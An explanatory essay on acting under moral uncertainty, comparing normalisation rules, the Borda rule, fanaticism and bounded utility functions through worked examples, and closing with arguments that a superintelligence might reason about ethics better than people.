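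### Armstrong's five rules

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked on the problem with the same three people, considers an agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is right. The agent must choose a policy, a plan for what to do in each situation. Armstrong treats the expected utility of a random policy as a statistical variable and compares five ways of fixing its scale, without finding a clear winner. The table applies the five methods to the donor, treating each of the four options as a policy. The last two columns show credence times 10 points, divided by the scale, omitting constants that don't affect the ranking.

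| What the rule makes equal | Scale of Theory 1 | Scale of Theory 2 | Campaign | Health programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | 10 | 10 | 0.48 | **0.52** |
| Average to best | 7.5 | 5 | 0.64 | **1.04** |
| Worst to average | 2.5 | 5 | **1.92** | 1.04 |
| Standard deviation | 4.33 | 5 | **1.11** | 1.04 |
| Mean difference between two random policies | 3.75 | 5 | **1.28** | 1.04 |

Three of the rules give the money to the campaign and two give it to a health programme. Armstrong likes the second rule most, because the job of an agent with a single utility function is to get from a random outcome to the best one. He sees no similar meaning in the gap between disaster and a random policy. But he finds that the crudest rule, equal range, has the best formal properties.

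Adding a copy of an existing option, meaning one with the same score on every theory, doesn't affect equal range because the best and worst scores stay the same. It can affect the other four rules. The donor's two health programmes are copies. If a third became available, the campaign's lead under equal variance would double to about 0.14, so adding another option that scores well on Theory 2 would make that theory less influential.

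Armstrong worries more about irrelevant differences between possible worlds. Suppose the agent will learn, before acting, whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected. No utility function depends on this, but a policy can now specify a different act for each case. A random policy therefore makes two independent choices instead of one, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. If the two cases are equally likely, this halves the variance from that part of the decision. If the agent will learn the star's colour in only some of the situations it might face, a theory with most of its stakes in those situations gains up to about 41% in influence. Equal range is unaffected, because the best policy chooses the best act in both cases.

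In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader suggests giving a dollar the same value on every theory. This avoids basing decisions on remote utopias and disasters, but the reader noticed a problem when a theory has diminishing returns. Spending less on that theory raises the value of its next dollar, so the rule scales the theory down and the agent spends even less on it, until it spends nothing.

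### The Borda rule for theories that only rank

When theories only rank options, there is no range or variance to equalise. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent weights each score by its credence in the theory and chooses the option with the highest total.

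Their example is Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot if she acquits him, and people will die. Her credence is divided among three theories:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (35%) | convict | retrial | acquit |
| Common-sense morality (34%) | retrial | acquit | convict |
| A theory based on duties (31%) | acquit | retrial | convict |

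Under My Favourite Theory she should convict, but theories with a combined 65% of her credence rank that option last. The Borda totals are −0.60 for convicting, 0.68 for a retrial and −0.08 for acquitting, so a retrial wins. This seems right, because no theory ranks a retrial below second.

A retrial would also win if we compared the options in pairs, as in a round-robin tournament. MacAskill and colleagues reject rules that always choose the winner of such a tournament, because with more options, greater confidence in a theory can lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower, which can't happen under the Borda rule. In one of their cases, a military commander raises her credence in a theory from 1/16 to 1/4, and under a standard tournament rule she then switches from the option the theory ranks second to the one it ranks third.

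The Borda rule is also the only rule that scores options by rank and makes all the options tie whenever every pair is equally likely to be ranked either way. This property isn't obviously desirable. Someone divided equally between the rankings X–Y–Z and Z–Y–X might sensibly prefer Y as a compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference is a form of risk aversion, and that an agent that is neutral about risk elsewhere should be neutral here too.

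If the donor's theories only ranked the options, the campaign's Borda score would be 0.48 × 3 − 0.52 × 2 = 0.40 and each health programme's would be −0.48 + 0.52 × 2 = 0.56, so a health programme would win. But MacAskill and colleagues later suggest rescaling Borda scores to equal variance as well, which matters when some options are tied. The campaign then wins by 0.07 again.

### Which options count

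Suppose the donor's bank rules out leaving the money idle, an option nobody would have chosen anyway. The remaining scores are 10, 0 and 0 on Theory 1 and 0, 10 and 10 on Theory 2. Both standard deviations are now 4.71, so the more probable theory determines the choice, and the money goes to a health programme instead of the campaign.

The Borda rule has the same weakness. In another example from the 2020 book, a manager must choose among a single mother, a well-qualified graduate and a young man from a poor background.

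| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory (30%) | mother | graduate | young man |
| Non-consequentialism (30%) | graduate | young man | mother |
| Consequentialism (40%) | young man | mother | graduate |

By the Borda rule, he should hire the young man, but if the mother withdraws, he should hire the graduate. Both cases violate Contraction Consistency, the condition that removing options you wouldn't choose should not affect what you choose.

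MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious this is. They doubt one argument for the condition, which is that people who violate it might be open to money pumps. Another argument is that voting rules without it encourage people to misreport their preferences. That matters in elections, but moral theories aren't voters who could misreport their rankings.

They take a related problem more seriously. In an example from Graham Oddie, a woman can save five people from a runaway train by flicking a switch, which will kill one person, or by pushing a man onto the track. With her credences, the Borda rule favours the switch. If she can flick it either left or right, and we count these as two options, the rule favours doing nothing. Their solution is to give each option a weight, called its measure, with all the weights adding up to one. When an option divides in two, so does its measure. The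 variance formula becomes

σᵢ² = Σ m(a) × (CWᵢ(a) − μᵢ)²

where m(a) is the measure of option *a* and μᵢ is now a weighted average.

This makes the result independent of how finely we divide the options, but only once we have the measure. If the donor's four options weigh ¼ each, the campaign wins. If the two health programmes are versions of one option, the natural weights are ⅓ for the campaign, ⅙ for each programme and ⅓ for leaving the money idle. Both theories then have a standard deviation of 4.71, and a health programme wins.

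Normalising over all conceivable options would avoid the dependence on which ones happen to be available. The exchange rate would then be the same in every decision, whatever the donor's bank allows. But the donor would need the standard deviation of each theory's scores over everything anyone could ever do. The campaign wins if Theory 2's standard deviation is more than about 8% larger than Theory 1's, and nobody could estimate either figure that closely.

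Equal range often cannot be applied at all on this approach, because theories such as total utilitarianism have no best or worst conceivable option. Equal variance can still work if the measure gives extreme options little enough weight, but it then depends even more on the choice of measure. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise over the available options, largely because people can actually do it.

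### Singer and the Dude

When there are only two options, the verdict of the equal-variance rule depends only on the agent's credences. The options are two standard deviations apart on every theory that prefers one to the other, so under this rule the agent should choose whichever is more likely to be right. For the person who is 51% confident that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, the rule would permit the harm that MacAskill and Ord called reckless.

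Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, bases an objection on this. He imagines someone with equal credence in Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion modelled on a character in the 1998 film *The Big Lebowski*. Its main teaching is that life is short and complicated, so we should take it easy. Intuitively, this person should give far more of her time and money to helping others than to bowling and drinking cocktails. But after normalisation, Dudeism has as much influence as Singer's view. If her credence in Dudeism were 51%, normalisation would favour bowling in a straight choice between bowling and helping others.

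Dudeism is partly a view about how little is at stake, and normalisation removes that part. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence, but one that rates bowling a millionth of a point above charity has as much influence as its credence allows. It is hard to believe that so small a difference should matter so much.

MacAskill and colleagues could answer that Singer's view and Dudeism are comparable, since more is clearly at stake on Singer's, and that they recommend normalisation only where comparisons fail. Baker acknowledges this, but points out that they also discuss normalisation as a cure for fanaticism, which arises when a theory's stakes are comparable with those of other theories but enormous. An agent that normalises to escape such a theory also loses the reason for favouring Singer's view over Dudeism. MacAskill and colleagues could therefore keep normalisation as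 a fallback, but they would have to give up using it against fanaticism.

An agent will usually have some theories that share a scale and some that don't. Combining the comparable ones first and then setting the result against the rest can go wrong, as another of the book's examples shows. Suppose an agent has 4/9 credence in a theory that gives only a ranking, with X above Y above Z. Two comparable theories, with credences of 2/9 and 3/9, score X, Y and Z as 20, 10, 0 and 0, 10, 20 respectively. Combined, these two theories favour Z, which wins because their joint credence of 5/9 outweighs the first theory's 4/9. But if the agent loses all confidence in the 2/9 theory, the first theory's share rises to 4/7 and X wins, even though X was the abandoned theory's top option.

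MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively normalise everything in one step, treating each group of comparable theories as a unit. Singer's view and Dudeism would keep their relative stakes within such a group. But adding a high-stakes theory to the group would stretch its common scale and reduce the other members' influence relative to theories outside it.

### A sequence of choices that is worse on every theory

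In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), Gustafsson showed that My Favourite Theory, which he had earlier defended, can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory the agent takes seriously. The Borda rule, equal range and equal variance can do the same when they compare only the available options.

Suppose an agent finds two theories equally likely and is about to read a new paper that contains a strong argument for one of them. It doesn't know which. After reading, its credence in the favoured theory will be 0.6. It will then face one of two decisions, each between options called Up and Down:

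| | Up: Theory 1, Theory 2 | Down: Theory 1, Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If the paper favours Theory 1 | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| If the paper favours Theory 2 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

In each decision, Up is better according to the theory that the agent now finds more probable. There are only two options, so all the rules just mentioned recommend Up, whichever way the argument goes.

The agent can evaluate this plan before it reads the paper. If Theory 1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper favours it. Always choosing Up therefore has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on Theory 1 and, by symmetry, 3.4 on Theory 2. Always choosing Down scores 4 on both, so the agent can be certain, without comparing the theories, that it is following the worse plan. The same happens whenever its credence in the favoured theory ends up above 0.5 but below 0.75.

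Because it may seem odd that the stakes depend on what the paper argues, Gustafsson gives a second version in which a separate chance event determines which decision the agent faces. With a credence of 0.6 again, the recommended plan scores 5.3 on both theories, and the alternative scores 6.

The problem arises because the exchange rate between the theories changes from one decision to the other. Suppose we multiply all the Theory 2 scores by k. If the paper favours Theory 1, MEC recommends Up when 0.6 × 1 is greater than 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5. If the paper favours Theory 2, MEC recommends Up when 0.6k is greater than 0.4 × 3, so k must be above 2. No value of k meets both conditions, so MEC with a constant exchange rate never recommends Up in both decisions. Equal range and equal variance both set k to 1/3 in the first decision and 3 in the second.

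Gustafsson argues against saving these rules by having the agent choose a plan at the start and stick to it. He says the agent would then have to ignore the new moral evidence, which doesn't seem conscientious, and that no moment is special enough to fix every later choice. Normalising over all the options in the whole sequence would also avoid the bad plan, but what the agent should do now would then depend on options it can no longer reach.

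A fixed measure over all conceivable options would avoid the problem by keeping the exchange rate constant. Gustafsson objects that nobody has justified a particular measure. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggested using the agent's credences about possible options before it had any evidence, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on those. He adds that a measure helps when we describe one option as two, but not when a real duplicate becomes available.

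### A convention in place of a comparison

Sepielli objects that Lockhart's rule compares the stakes of the same two theories differently in different decisions. Defenders of equal variance reply that an agent that normalises isn't contradicting itself, because it isn't comparing the theories' stakes. They see normalisation as a way to settle a decision that the theories leave open, and don't claim that equal variance reveals how much is really at stake under each theory.

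That answers Sepielli but not Gustafsson, whose argument needs only the expected scores within each theory. It also means that normalisation replaces the missing exchange rate with a convention. Equal say narrows the choice of convention, but an agent still has to decide which measure of spread to use and which options to count, and either decision can change where the donor's whole gift goes. A committee would have good reason to adopt a convention that is simple, easy to apply or hard to manipulate, but these qualities are not evidence about whether hens matter as much as Theory 1 implies.

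Gustafsson suggests that MEC may be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary, provided that the agent never changes it. The other possibility he mentions is that rationality requires being certain of one moral theory, but he admits this is little help to someone who isn't. A constant rate would keep the donor from adopting plans that are worse on both theories. But every constant rate does this equally well, including those just below 1.08, where the money goes to a health programme, and those just above, where it goes to the hens.

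## Bounded utilities and theories that claim enormous stakes

A constant exchange rate puts no limit on how large a theory's scores can be, so a theory that the donor thinks is almost certainly false can decide where the money goes. This is the problem of fanaticism. Baker illustrates it with an agent whose credence is 0.99999 in a moderate moral theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one:

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
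|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Option Y | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 |

Under MEC the agent should choose Y, although it is 99.999% sure that X is better. With these scores, MEC recommends Y whenever the agent's credence in the fanatical theory is above five in a million. If the theory's stakes were a thousand times larger, a credence of about five in a billion would be enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a fanatical agent as one who would give up any certain good result for a chance, however small, of some much better result, with a neutral result otherwise. The agent would also accept any certain bad result to avoid a tiny chance of something much worse. Anyone who maximises expected value is fanatical if value has no upper or lower limit. In Bostrom's example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical amount of value in return for your wallet. The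 promise is almost certainly a lie, but if it is large enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

### Infinite stakes

MacAskill and colleagues describe a man named Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, and 1% in an absolutist theory, on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If we score the absolute prohibition as minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is also minus infinity, and the same holds for any credence above zero in the absolutist theory.

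Keeping quiet also has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, because Doug should have some credence in a view on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die. Almost any act is infinitely right on one theory and infinitely wrong on another. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so MEC can't rank any act above another. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks MEC".

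The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that it may be irrational to give such theories any real credence. MacAskill and colleagues disagree, because a credence of zero would mean no evidence could change Doug's mind. If all his intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection, he would surely have some reason to take it seriously.

Using a number system that handles infinities doesn't help much. In the surreal numbers, an infinite quantity ω minus itself is zero and half of ω is less than ω, so expectations no longer have to be undefined. But any ordinary fraction of ω is still larger than every finite number, so theories with infinite stakes still outweigh all the others. Another proposal is to subtract each option's chance of an infinitely bad result from its chance of an infinitely good one, and choose the option with the highest difference. Baker points out that this can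 favour near-certain suffering on an enormous scale over a guaranteed, astronomically large finite good.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that none of this is unique to morality. Everyone should give some probability to an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, so ordinary expected utility theory has the same problem. They know of no wholly satisfactory solution, but they expect that whatever works best for empirical uncertainty will also work best for moral uncertainty. This is a good answer to anyone who treats fanaticism as proof that moral uncertainty is a special case, but it doesn't help Doug decide what to do.

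They add two suggestions for Doug. He could treat absolutism as a theory that only ranks options, and combine it with the others by the Borda rule. He could also question which value the two theories agree on. If the theories agree about the value of a life, lying is infinitely bad on absolutism. If they agree about how bad a lie is, lying is an ordinary wrong on both, and saving a life is hugely important on utilitarianism but almost negligible on absolutism. Doug can divide his credence in utilitarianism between these two versions. In the book's figures, he should lie if his credence in the version that agrees about lying is more than 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.01%.

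That is the right verdict, but for an odd reason. It depends on how two views that Doug thinks are very improbable weigh against each other. The utilitarianism he finds far more plausible, which has ordinary finite stakes, could only break a tie.

### Solutions from decision theory

Baker doubts that solutions to the empirical problem will carry over to moral theories. One popular proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, as it does under My Favourite Theory. An agent that divided utilitarianism into enough versions would ignore all of them, because each would have a very small probability.

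Buchak's risk-averse rule reduces the weight of small probabilities without ignoring them. If the agent squares the probability of doing better than the worst result, the 0.00001 in Baker's example becomes one in ten billion, and X wins. But Y wins again if we raise its score on the fanatical theory from 1,000,000 to 100 billion.

A third proposal is to ignore possibilities we know to be false. We know the mugger is lying, so we can keep our wallets even if our credence in the story isn't zero. Baker replies that we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Absolute prohibitions have had serious defenders, including Kant. Longtermism, roughly the view that many of our choices matter enormously because they affect vast numbers of future people, has had serious defenders too.

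Amplified theories, which agree with a familiar theory about every choice but put more at stake, are even harder to exclude than the mugger's story. The hypothesis that the mugger is lying explains what we see much better than his story does, but an amplified theory is as simple as the original and fits our judgements about cases equally well. This difference between empirical and moral uncertainty weakens the hope that one solution will work for both.

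### A bound inside each theory

The standard response to fanaticism in decision theory is a bounded utility function, which never rises above one fixed number or falls below another. For moral uncertainty, the bound could apply to each theory's choiceworthiness scores or to a utility function that the agent applies to those scores.

Baker objects to putting a bound inside each theory because some credible theories don't have one. On total utilitarianism, every additional happy life makes the world better by the same amount, however many there are already. He quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who thinks it ethically problematic to insist on a bound because we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from what we do, and the welfare of each matters as much as that of the orphans already counted.

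A version of utilitarianism whose scores level off would not stop fanaticism, because it would be a rival to the unbounded version, and even a little credence in the unbounded version is enough for fanaticism to return. One might also argue that a moral theory's scores are the utilities an agent ought to adopt, and that every rational utility function is bounded. Baker answers that it seems perfectly rational to value each extra happy day as much as the one before, and to be neutral about risk when pursuing such days. We can't be certain that this is irrational, so we can't be certain that unbounded moral theories are false.

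A bound would also have to be low. The fanatical theory in Baker's example could already be bounded, with a maximum of 1,000,000. At a credence of 0.00001, its maximum would have to be below 500,000 to keep it from deciding that choice, and a theory with a smaller credence could decide it with a higher maximum. So anyone who proposes bounding all theories also has to say how high each maximum may be compared with the stakes on the other theories.

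### A bound on the agent's own utility

Because utility can rise more slowly than value, an agent can accept the theories' choiceworthiness scores, convert them with a bounded function and maximise the expected result. Baker calls this rule Maximize Expected Utility, or MEU, and tries it with

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, whose graph is S-shaped. For small scores U(x) is almost equal to x, and for large ones it levels off at 100 or −100. Baker's first example becomes:

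| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 9.97 | 5.00 | 9.97 |
| Option Y | 5.00 | 100 | 5.00 |

The fanatical theory now adds only 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001 to the total for Y, so the agent chooses X. To choose Y, the agent would need a credence of about 5% in the fanatical theory, whereas before it needed only five in a million. An infinite score also converts to 100, so the agent can treat infinite stakes the same way.

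Baker then changes the example. The agent has a credence of 0.49 in one theory and 0.51 in another, and a great deal is at stake on both:

| | First theory (0.49) | Second theory (0.51) | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49 |
| Option Y | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 51 |

X seems the right choice, because the stakes are ten times as high on the first theory and the credences are nearly equal. But U converts every score above 500 to a number between 99.99 and 100, so 100,000 and 10,000 both become practically 100. The choice then depends only on the credences, which favour Y.

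Baker acknowledges that a different bound would correct this verdict. If we replace the 100 in the formula with a number B, any B between about 5,100 and 520,000 gives the intuitive answer in both examples. But if the stakes in the second example were 1,000 times higher, at 100 million and 10 million, B would have to be above 5.1 million to favour X there, and the fanatical theory would then win in the first example. No single bound can stop that theory from winning and also reflect every tenfold difference in stakes between credible theories.

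Makins proposes a rule that uses the agent's desires in place of the theories' scores and needs no fixed formula. Someone might be less moved by a theory because its demands are so extreme. High stakes can then influence that person without outweighing everything else.

### The cost of levelling off

A bounded utility function makes an agent very cautious about large gains and reckless about large losses. If each life saved counts as one unit, an agent with Baker's function would prefer a given chance of saving 265 lives to a chance 99% as large of saving everyone on Earth. It would also prefer a 99% chance that everyone dies to the certainty that 265 people die, because U is −99.007 for 265 deaths and never falls below −100.

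Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any way of avoiding such verdicts has serious drawbacks. Suppose you can save ten lives for certain, or exchange that for a 99% chance of saving a million times as many. If you accept, you can exchange that for a slightly smaller chance of saving a million times as many again, and so on. Each exchange looks good, but after 1,146 of them your chance of saving anyone is below one in 100,000.

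Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something good enough. They call it timid if it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Someone who rejects both recklessness and timidity has to give up transitivity. A bounded agent is timid because, at some point in a series of gambles with larger payoffs and slightly lower chances of success, it refuses a payoff a million times as large to avoid a 1% reduction in its chance of success.

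MacAskill and colleagues are also doubtful about bounded moral theories, partly because such theories make present choices depend on the past. Suppose we apply Baker's function to all the value there has ever been. Ten extra units are worth 9.97 if no value existed before, but only 0.09 if 300 units already existed. We could start from zero at each decision, but then the result would depend on how we group decisions. Saving 100 lives on each of ten occasions would score 762 altogether, while saving 1,000 lives at once would score 100.

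Hayden Wilkinson and others defend fanaticism with a related idea, that one prospect should be better overall than another if it is better for some group of people and equally good for everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version for individuals. If there are 1,000 people, you could either give 1 unit of benefit to one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving all of them 1.1 units each. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would get more from the gamble, so all 1,000 have reason to prefer it. Under Baker's function, however, the sure benefit is worth about 1 and the gamble only 0.1.

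This argument is strong because the bounded agent overrides the interests of everyone affected, but it doesn't by itself establish full fanaticism. The encyclopedia notes that someone who maximises expected average welfare, with a limit on how well off any one person can be, would also accept the gamble.

### Arguments in favour of a bound

Unbounded utilities also cause problems. In 1999 Vann McGee described a series of bets that an agent with unbounded utility would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. *Trust in Bayes*, a post that restates his argument, stresses that no outcome in it has infinite utility.

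A simple example of this kind uses a coin that is tossed until it lands heads. In the first bet, you lose 1 unit if the first heads comes on toss 1 and win 3 if it comes on toss 2. In the second, you lose 4 if it comes on toss 2 and win 9 if it comes on toss 3. In the third, you lose 10 if it comes on toss 3 and win 21 if it comes on toss 4. The series continues without end, with each loss one unit larger than the previous win, and each win one unit more than twice the loss in the same bet. Every bet has a positive expected value, starting with ¼ × 3 − ½ × 1 = ¼. But if you accept them all, you lose exactly 1 unit whichever toss first lands heads. The stakes must grow without limit, so nobody could offer the whole series to an agent with bounded utility.

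Nobody could offer infinitely many bets in practice either. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) don't think an agent is especially to blame in puzzles like McGee's, where every strategy is worse than some other, and they use a case with only a few choices instead. Lin values every dollar equally and has a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss lands heads, and doubles with each further toss. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so she values the ticket above any finite sum, though the prize itself is always finite.

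A stranger offers Lin $100 plus a ticket for a separate game in exchange for her ticket. The trip to make the exchange costs $50, less than the $100 she would receive, so she goes. At the door she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have kept it whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have foreseen that she would be better off staying home. If Lin's utility for dollars followed Baker's function, a St. Petersburg ticket would be worth only about $7.30 to her, and she would make the exchange.

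Russell and Isaacs fault Lin's preferences for violating a principle that extends a standard axiom of expected utility theory. The principle says that if one option is at least as good as another given each possibility on a list, and one of those possibilities must be true, then the first option is at least as good overall, even if the list is infinite. But the principle doesn't exclude infinite utilities. Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that agents who satisfy a closely related principle can have several levels of value, each of them bounded, and consult a lower level only to break ties on the higher ones. Doug could put honesty on the top level and lives on the next, and he would then let the ten people die. Russell and Isaacs's argument therefore gives Lin a reason to have a bound, but it doesn't rule out absolutism for Doug.

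The case for a bound also depends on which axioms we accept. Savage's axioms for expected utility imply that utility is bounded, but the forum post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes alternatives that allow unbounded utilities. It concludes that we can't infer a bound from Savage's axioms alone.

An unbounded utility function would be strange to live by. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that a fanatic would have to concentrate on tiny chances of infinite value. It would be suspiciously convenient if these chances always cancelled out exactly. Baker adds that accepting fanaticism under moral uncertainty would make studying theories with ever larger stakes a top priority, and would lead us into comparative religion and mysticism.

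In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by treating decision theory as a tool people may set aside when it leads to paradox. This is a reasonable policy for a person, since people did without decision theory for most of history. It is less useful to an agent that can only maximise expected utility, because such an agent must have some utility function, bounded or not.

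### A bound doesn't supply the exchange rate

Even if every moral theory were bounded, we would still need to compare them. Suppose the donor's scores on each theory run from 0 to 1. The farm-animal campaign then has an expected score of 0.48 and each health programme has 0.52. If we halve the Theory 2 scores, they still lie between 0 and 1 and still represent the same preferences over every gamble, but each health programme's expected score falls to 0.26, below the campaign's.

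Requiring every theory to use the whole interval from 0 to 1 would fix the exchange rate, but only by returning to the equal-range rule.

A bound on the agent's own utility needs even more information than MEC does. The function U takes scores on a common scale as its input, so someone must already have set the exchange rate, and the zero point now matters too. Suppose the donor's campaign scores 20 on Theory 1 and the other options score 0, so the campaign wins under both MEC and MEU. Adding 1,000 to every Theory 1 score makes no difference under MEC. Under MEU, it moves all those scores to the flat part of the curve, where 1,020 and 1,000 both convert to 100. The campaign loses its advantage, and the money goes to a health programme.

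The size of the unit matters too, even if we change it for both theories at once. If we measured choiceworthiness in units a hundredth as large, the scores of 20 and 10 would become 2,000 and 1,000. Both would convert to 100, and the donor would act on the more probable theory. The donor could avoid this by also raising the bound a hundredfold, but would first have to know what the original bound of 100 units represented. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't fix a zero or a unit for either theory, so they don't determine where the curve should level off.

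### Uncertainty about the bound

Baker's other objection to MEU is that an agent who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether, and how much, to be risk-averse about choiceworthiness. It would then have some credence in MEC and some in versions of MEU with different bounds. This is a case of the regress that arises when an agent doubts its own decision rule, but here the high-stakes theory can influence the answer.

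In Baker's first example, X scores 10 under MEC and 9.97 under MEU, while Y scores 15 under MEC and 5 under MEU. If the agent averages these scores by its credence in the two rules, Y wins when its credence in MEC is above about one half. If we raise the fanatical theory's stakes from a million to a billion, Y scores about 10,005 under MEC and still about 5 under MEU. A credence of 0.05% in MEC is then enough for Y to win, and if the stakes are infinite, any nonzero credence is enough.

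Averaging across the two rules applies MEC again at a higher level, which a defender of MEU can refuse to do. Baker accepts that we have no agreed theory for this kind of uncertainty, but he argues that the defender needs a reason to ignore a rule according to which so much more is at stake.

Uncertainty about where to put the bound can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent is sure that its utility should be bounded, but considers ever higher bounds and halves its credence each time the bound doubles. As with amplified theories, each possibility can then add the same amount to the total, so the credence-weighted average is unbounded even though each utility function in it is bounded.

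The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that anyone unsure whether value is bounded should mostly act like a fanatic. Suppose you think each view is 50% likely. You would rather have 10 billion units of value if value is unbounded than 50,000 units if it is bounded. But if value is unbounded, even a tiny chance of infinite value is better than 10 billion units. So you should prefer this tiny chance to the 50,000 units.

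In a comment on the post, Michael O'Connor objects that value may not be something we can count, and that different theories may not measure it on the same scale. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument only requires us to judge that some outcome on the unbounded view is better than some outcome on the bounded view, which doesn't require a common unit. But that judgement already compares the two theories, so someone who thinks they are incomparable can reject it. For anyone who accepts some exchange rate, however, its exact value makes no difference, because an infinite amount remains infinite whatever the rate.

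Baker suggests combining MEU with externalism about decision theory as one possible solution. An agent unsure whether to have a bound should then follow whichever decision theory is correct, with no further rule for hedging. The agent would take its moral doubts into account but not its doubts about the bound. This would stop the fanatical theory from returning at a higher level, but the agent would have to use the correct bound even if it could not find out what it was.

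## The case that a superintelligence would do better than people

A more intelligent agent might be able to work out where to put its bound. Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". To see how large that extent might be, we can divide acting under moral uncertainty into five tasks: finding the candidate theories, setting credences in them, setting a scale for comparing them, predicting consequences, and computing the answer and keeping to it.

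### Five tasks

Intelligence most clearly helps with predicting consequences. Suppose each of the donor's two health programmes has an independent 10% chance of achieving nothing. A donor who can't tell which will work should fund the farm-animal campaign, with an expected score of 4.8. A superintelligence that could tell would find at least one working programme 99% of the time, which raises the expected score to 0.99 × 5.2 + 0.01 × 4.8, or about 5.2. If it could also tell which theory is true, the expected score would be about 9.9. Knowing only which programmes work therefore provides less than a tenth of the possible gain. Factual knowledge would usually matter more, because few people's moral views conflict as sharply as the donor's two theories. Facts can also change moral credences. Some of the donor's doubt about Theory 1, like Sophie's doubt about chickens, may be factual doubt about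 what hens can feel.

A superintelligence should also find it easier to compute the answer. Under the Nash rule, Jenny did better when she made her two decisions together, choosing among four combinations. Thirty yes-or-no decisions have more than a billion combinations, so an agent that could plan across many decisions at once would find compromises that people miss. It could also act on the answer more reliably. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) points out in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people who decide that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change what they do. An artificial agent could keep its exchange rate constant even when the result was inconvenient, and so avoid Gustafsson's plans that are worse on every theory.

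Someone who divides all their credence between two moral theories also needs to look for others, because if the truth is a third theory that nobody has thought of, no weighting of the two will reveal it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, compare moral philosophy to a merry-go-round, because every theory so far has met with counterexamples. For example, hedonistic utilitarianism implies that we should plug ourselves into a machine that stimulates pleasure, and a theory based on duties might imply that we should keep a lunch appointment instead of stopping to save someone injured in a car crash. A superintelligence could examine far more theories and find their counterexamples sooner. It might find a theory that survives, or it might only reject theories faster than people do.

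A superintelligence could form better credences by reading more widely and being less biased. People are overconfident, and Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, adds that we often neglect the scale of a problem because we can't picture it. An agent without these faults could consider every published argument about animals and check whether their premises are acceptable in other cases. That would make it a better adviser, though the value of its advice to the donor depends on how often it is right.

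Setting the scale looks hardest, but intelligence could make the scale matter less. At a credence of 0.48 in Theory 1, the donor's choice changes if we multiply that theory's scores by more than about 1.08. If good arguments reduced the credence to 0.01, the multiplier would have to be above 99. (This is no protection against a theory with enormous stakes.)

A superintelligence could also invent better options. For example, a school-meals programme that improved children's health and replaced eggs from caged hens might score 9 on both theories. At the donor's original credences, it would be the best choice for any multiplier between about 0.12 and 9.75. The donor still wouldn't know the exchange rate, but would seldom need it to choose.

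### Philosophical knowledge without experiments

Bentham's Bulldog wrote the two essays as guest posts for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the transition to advanced AI might go. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, build AIs that answer important moral questions correctly, but he doesn't predict when this would happen. He thinks AIs that miss the right answers will probably still be closer to them than people are.

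He is optimistic partly because philosophy needs few experiments. A superintelligence working on a new drug would have to wait for laboratory results, while one working on population ethics could continue as fast as it could think. He accepts that this is a reason to expect any progress to be fast, and that it doesn't show there will be progress.

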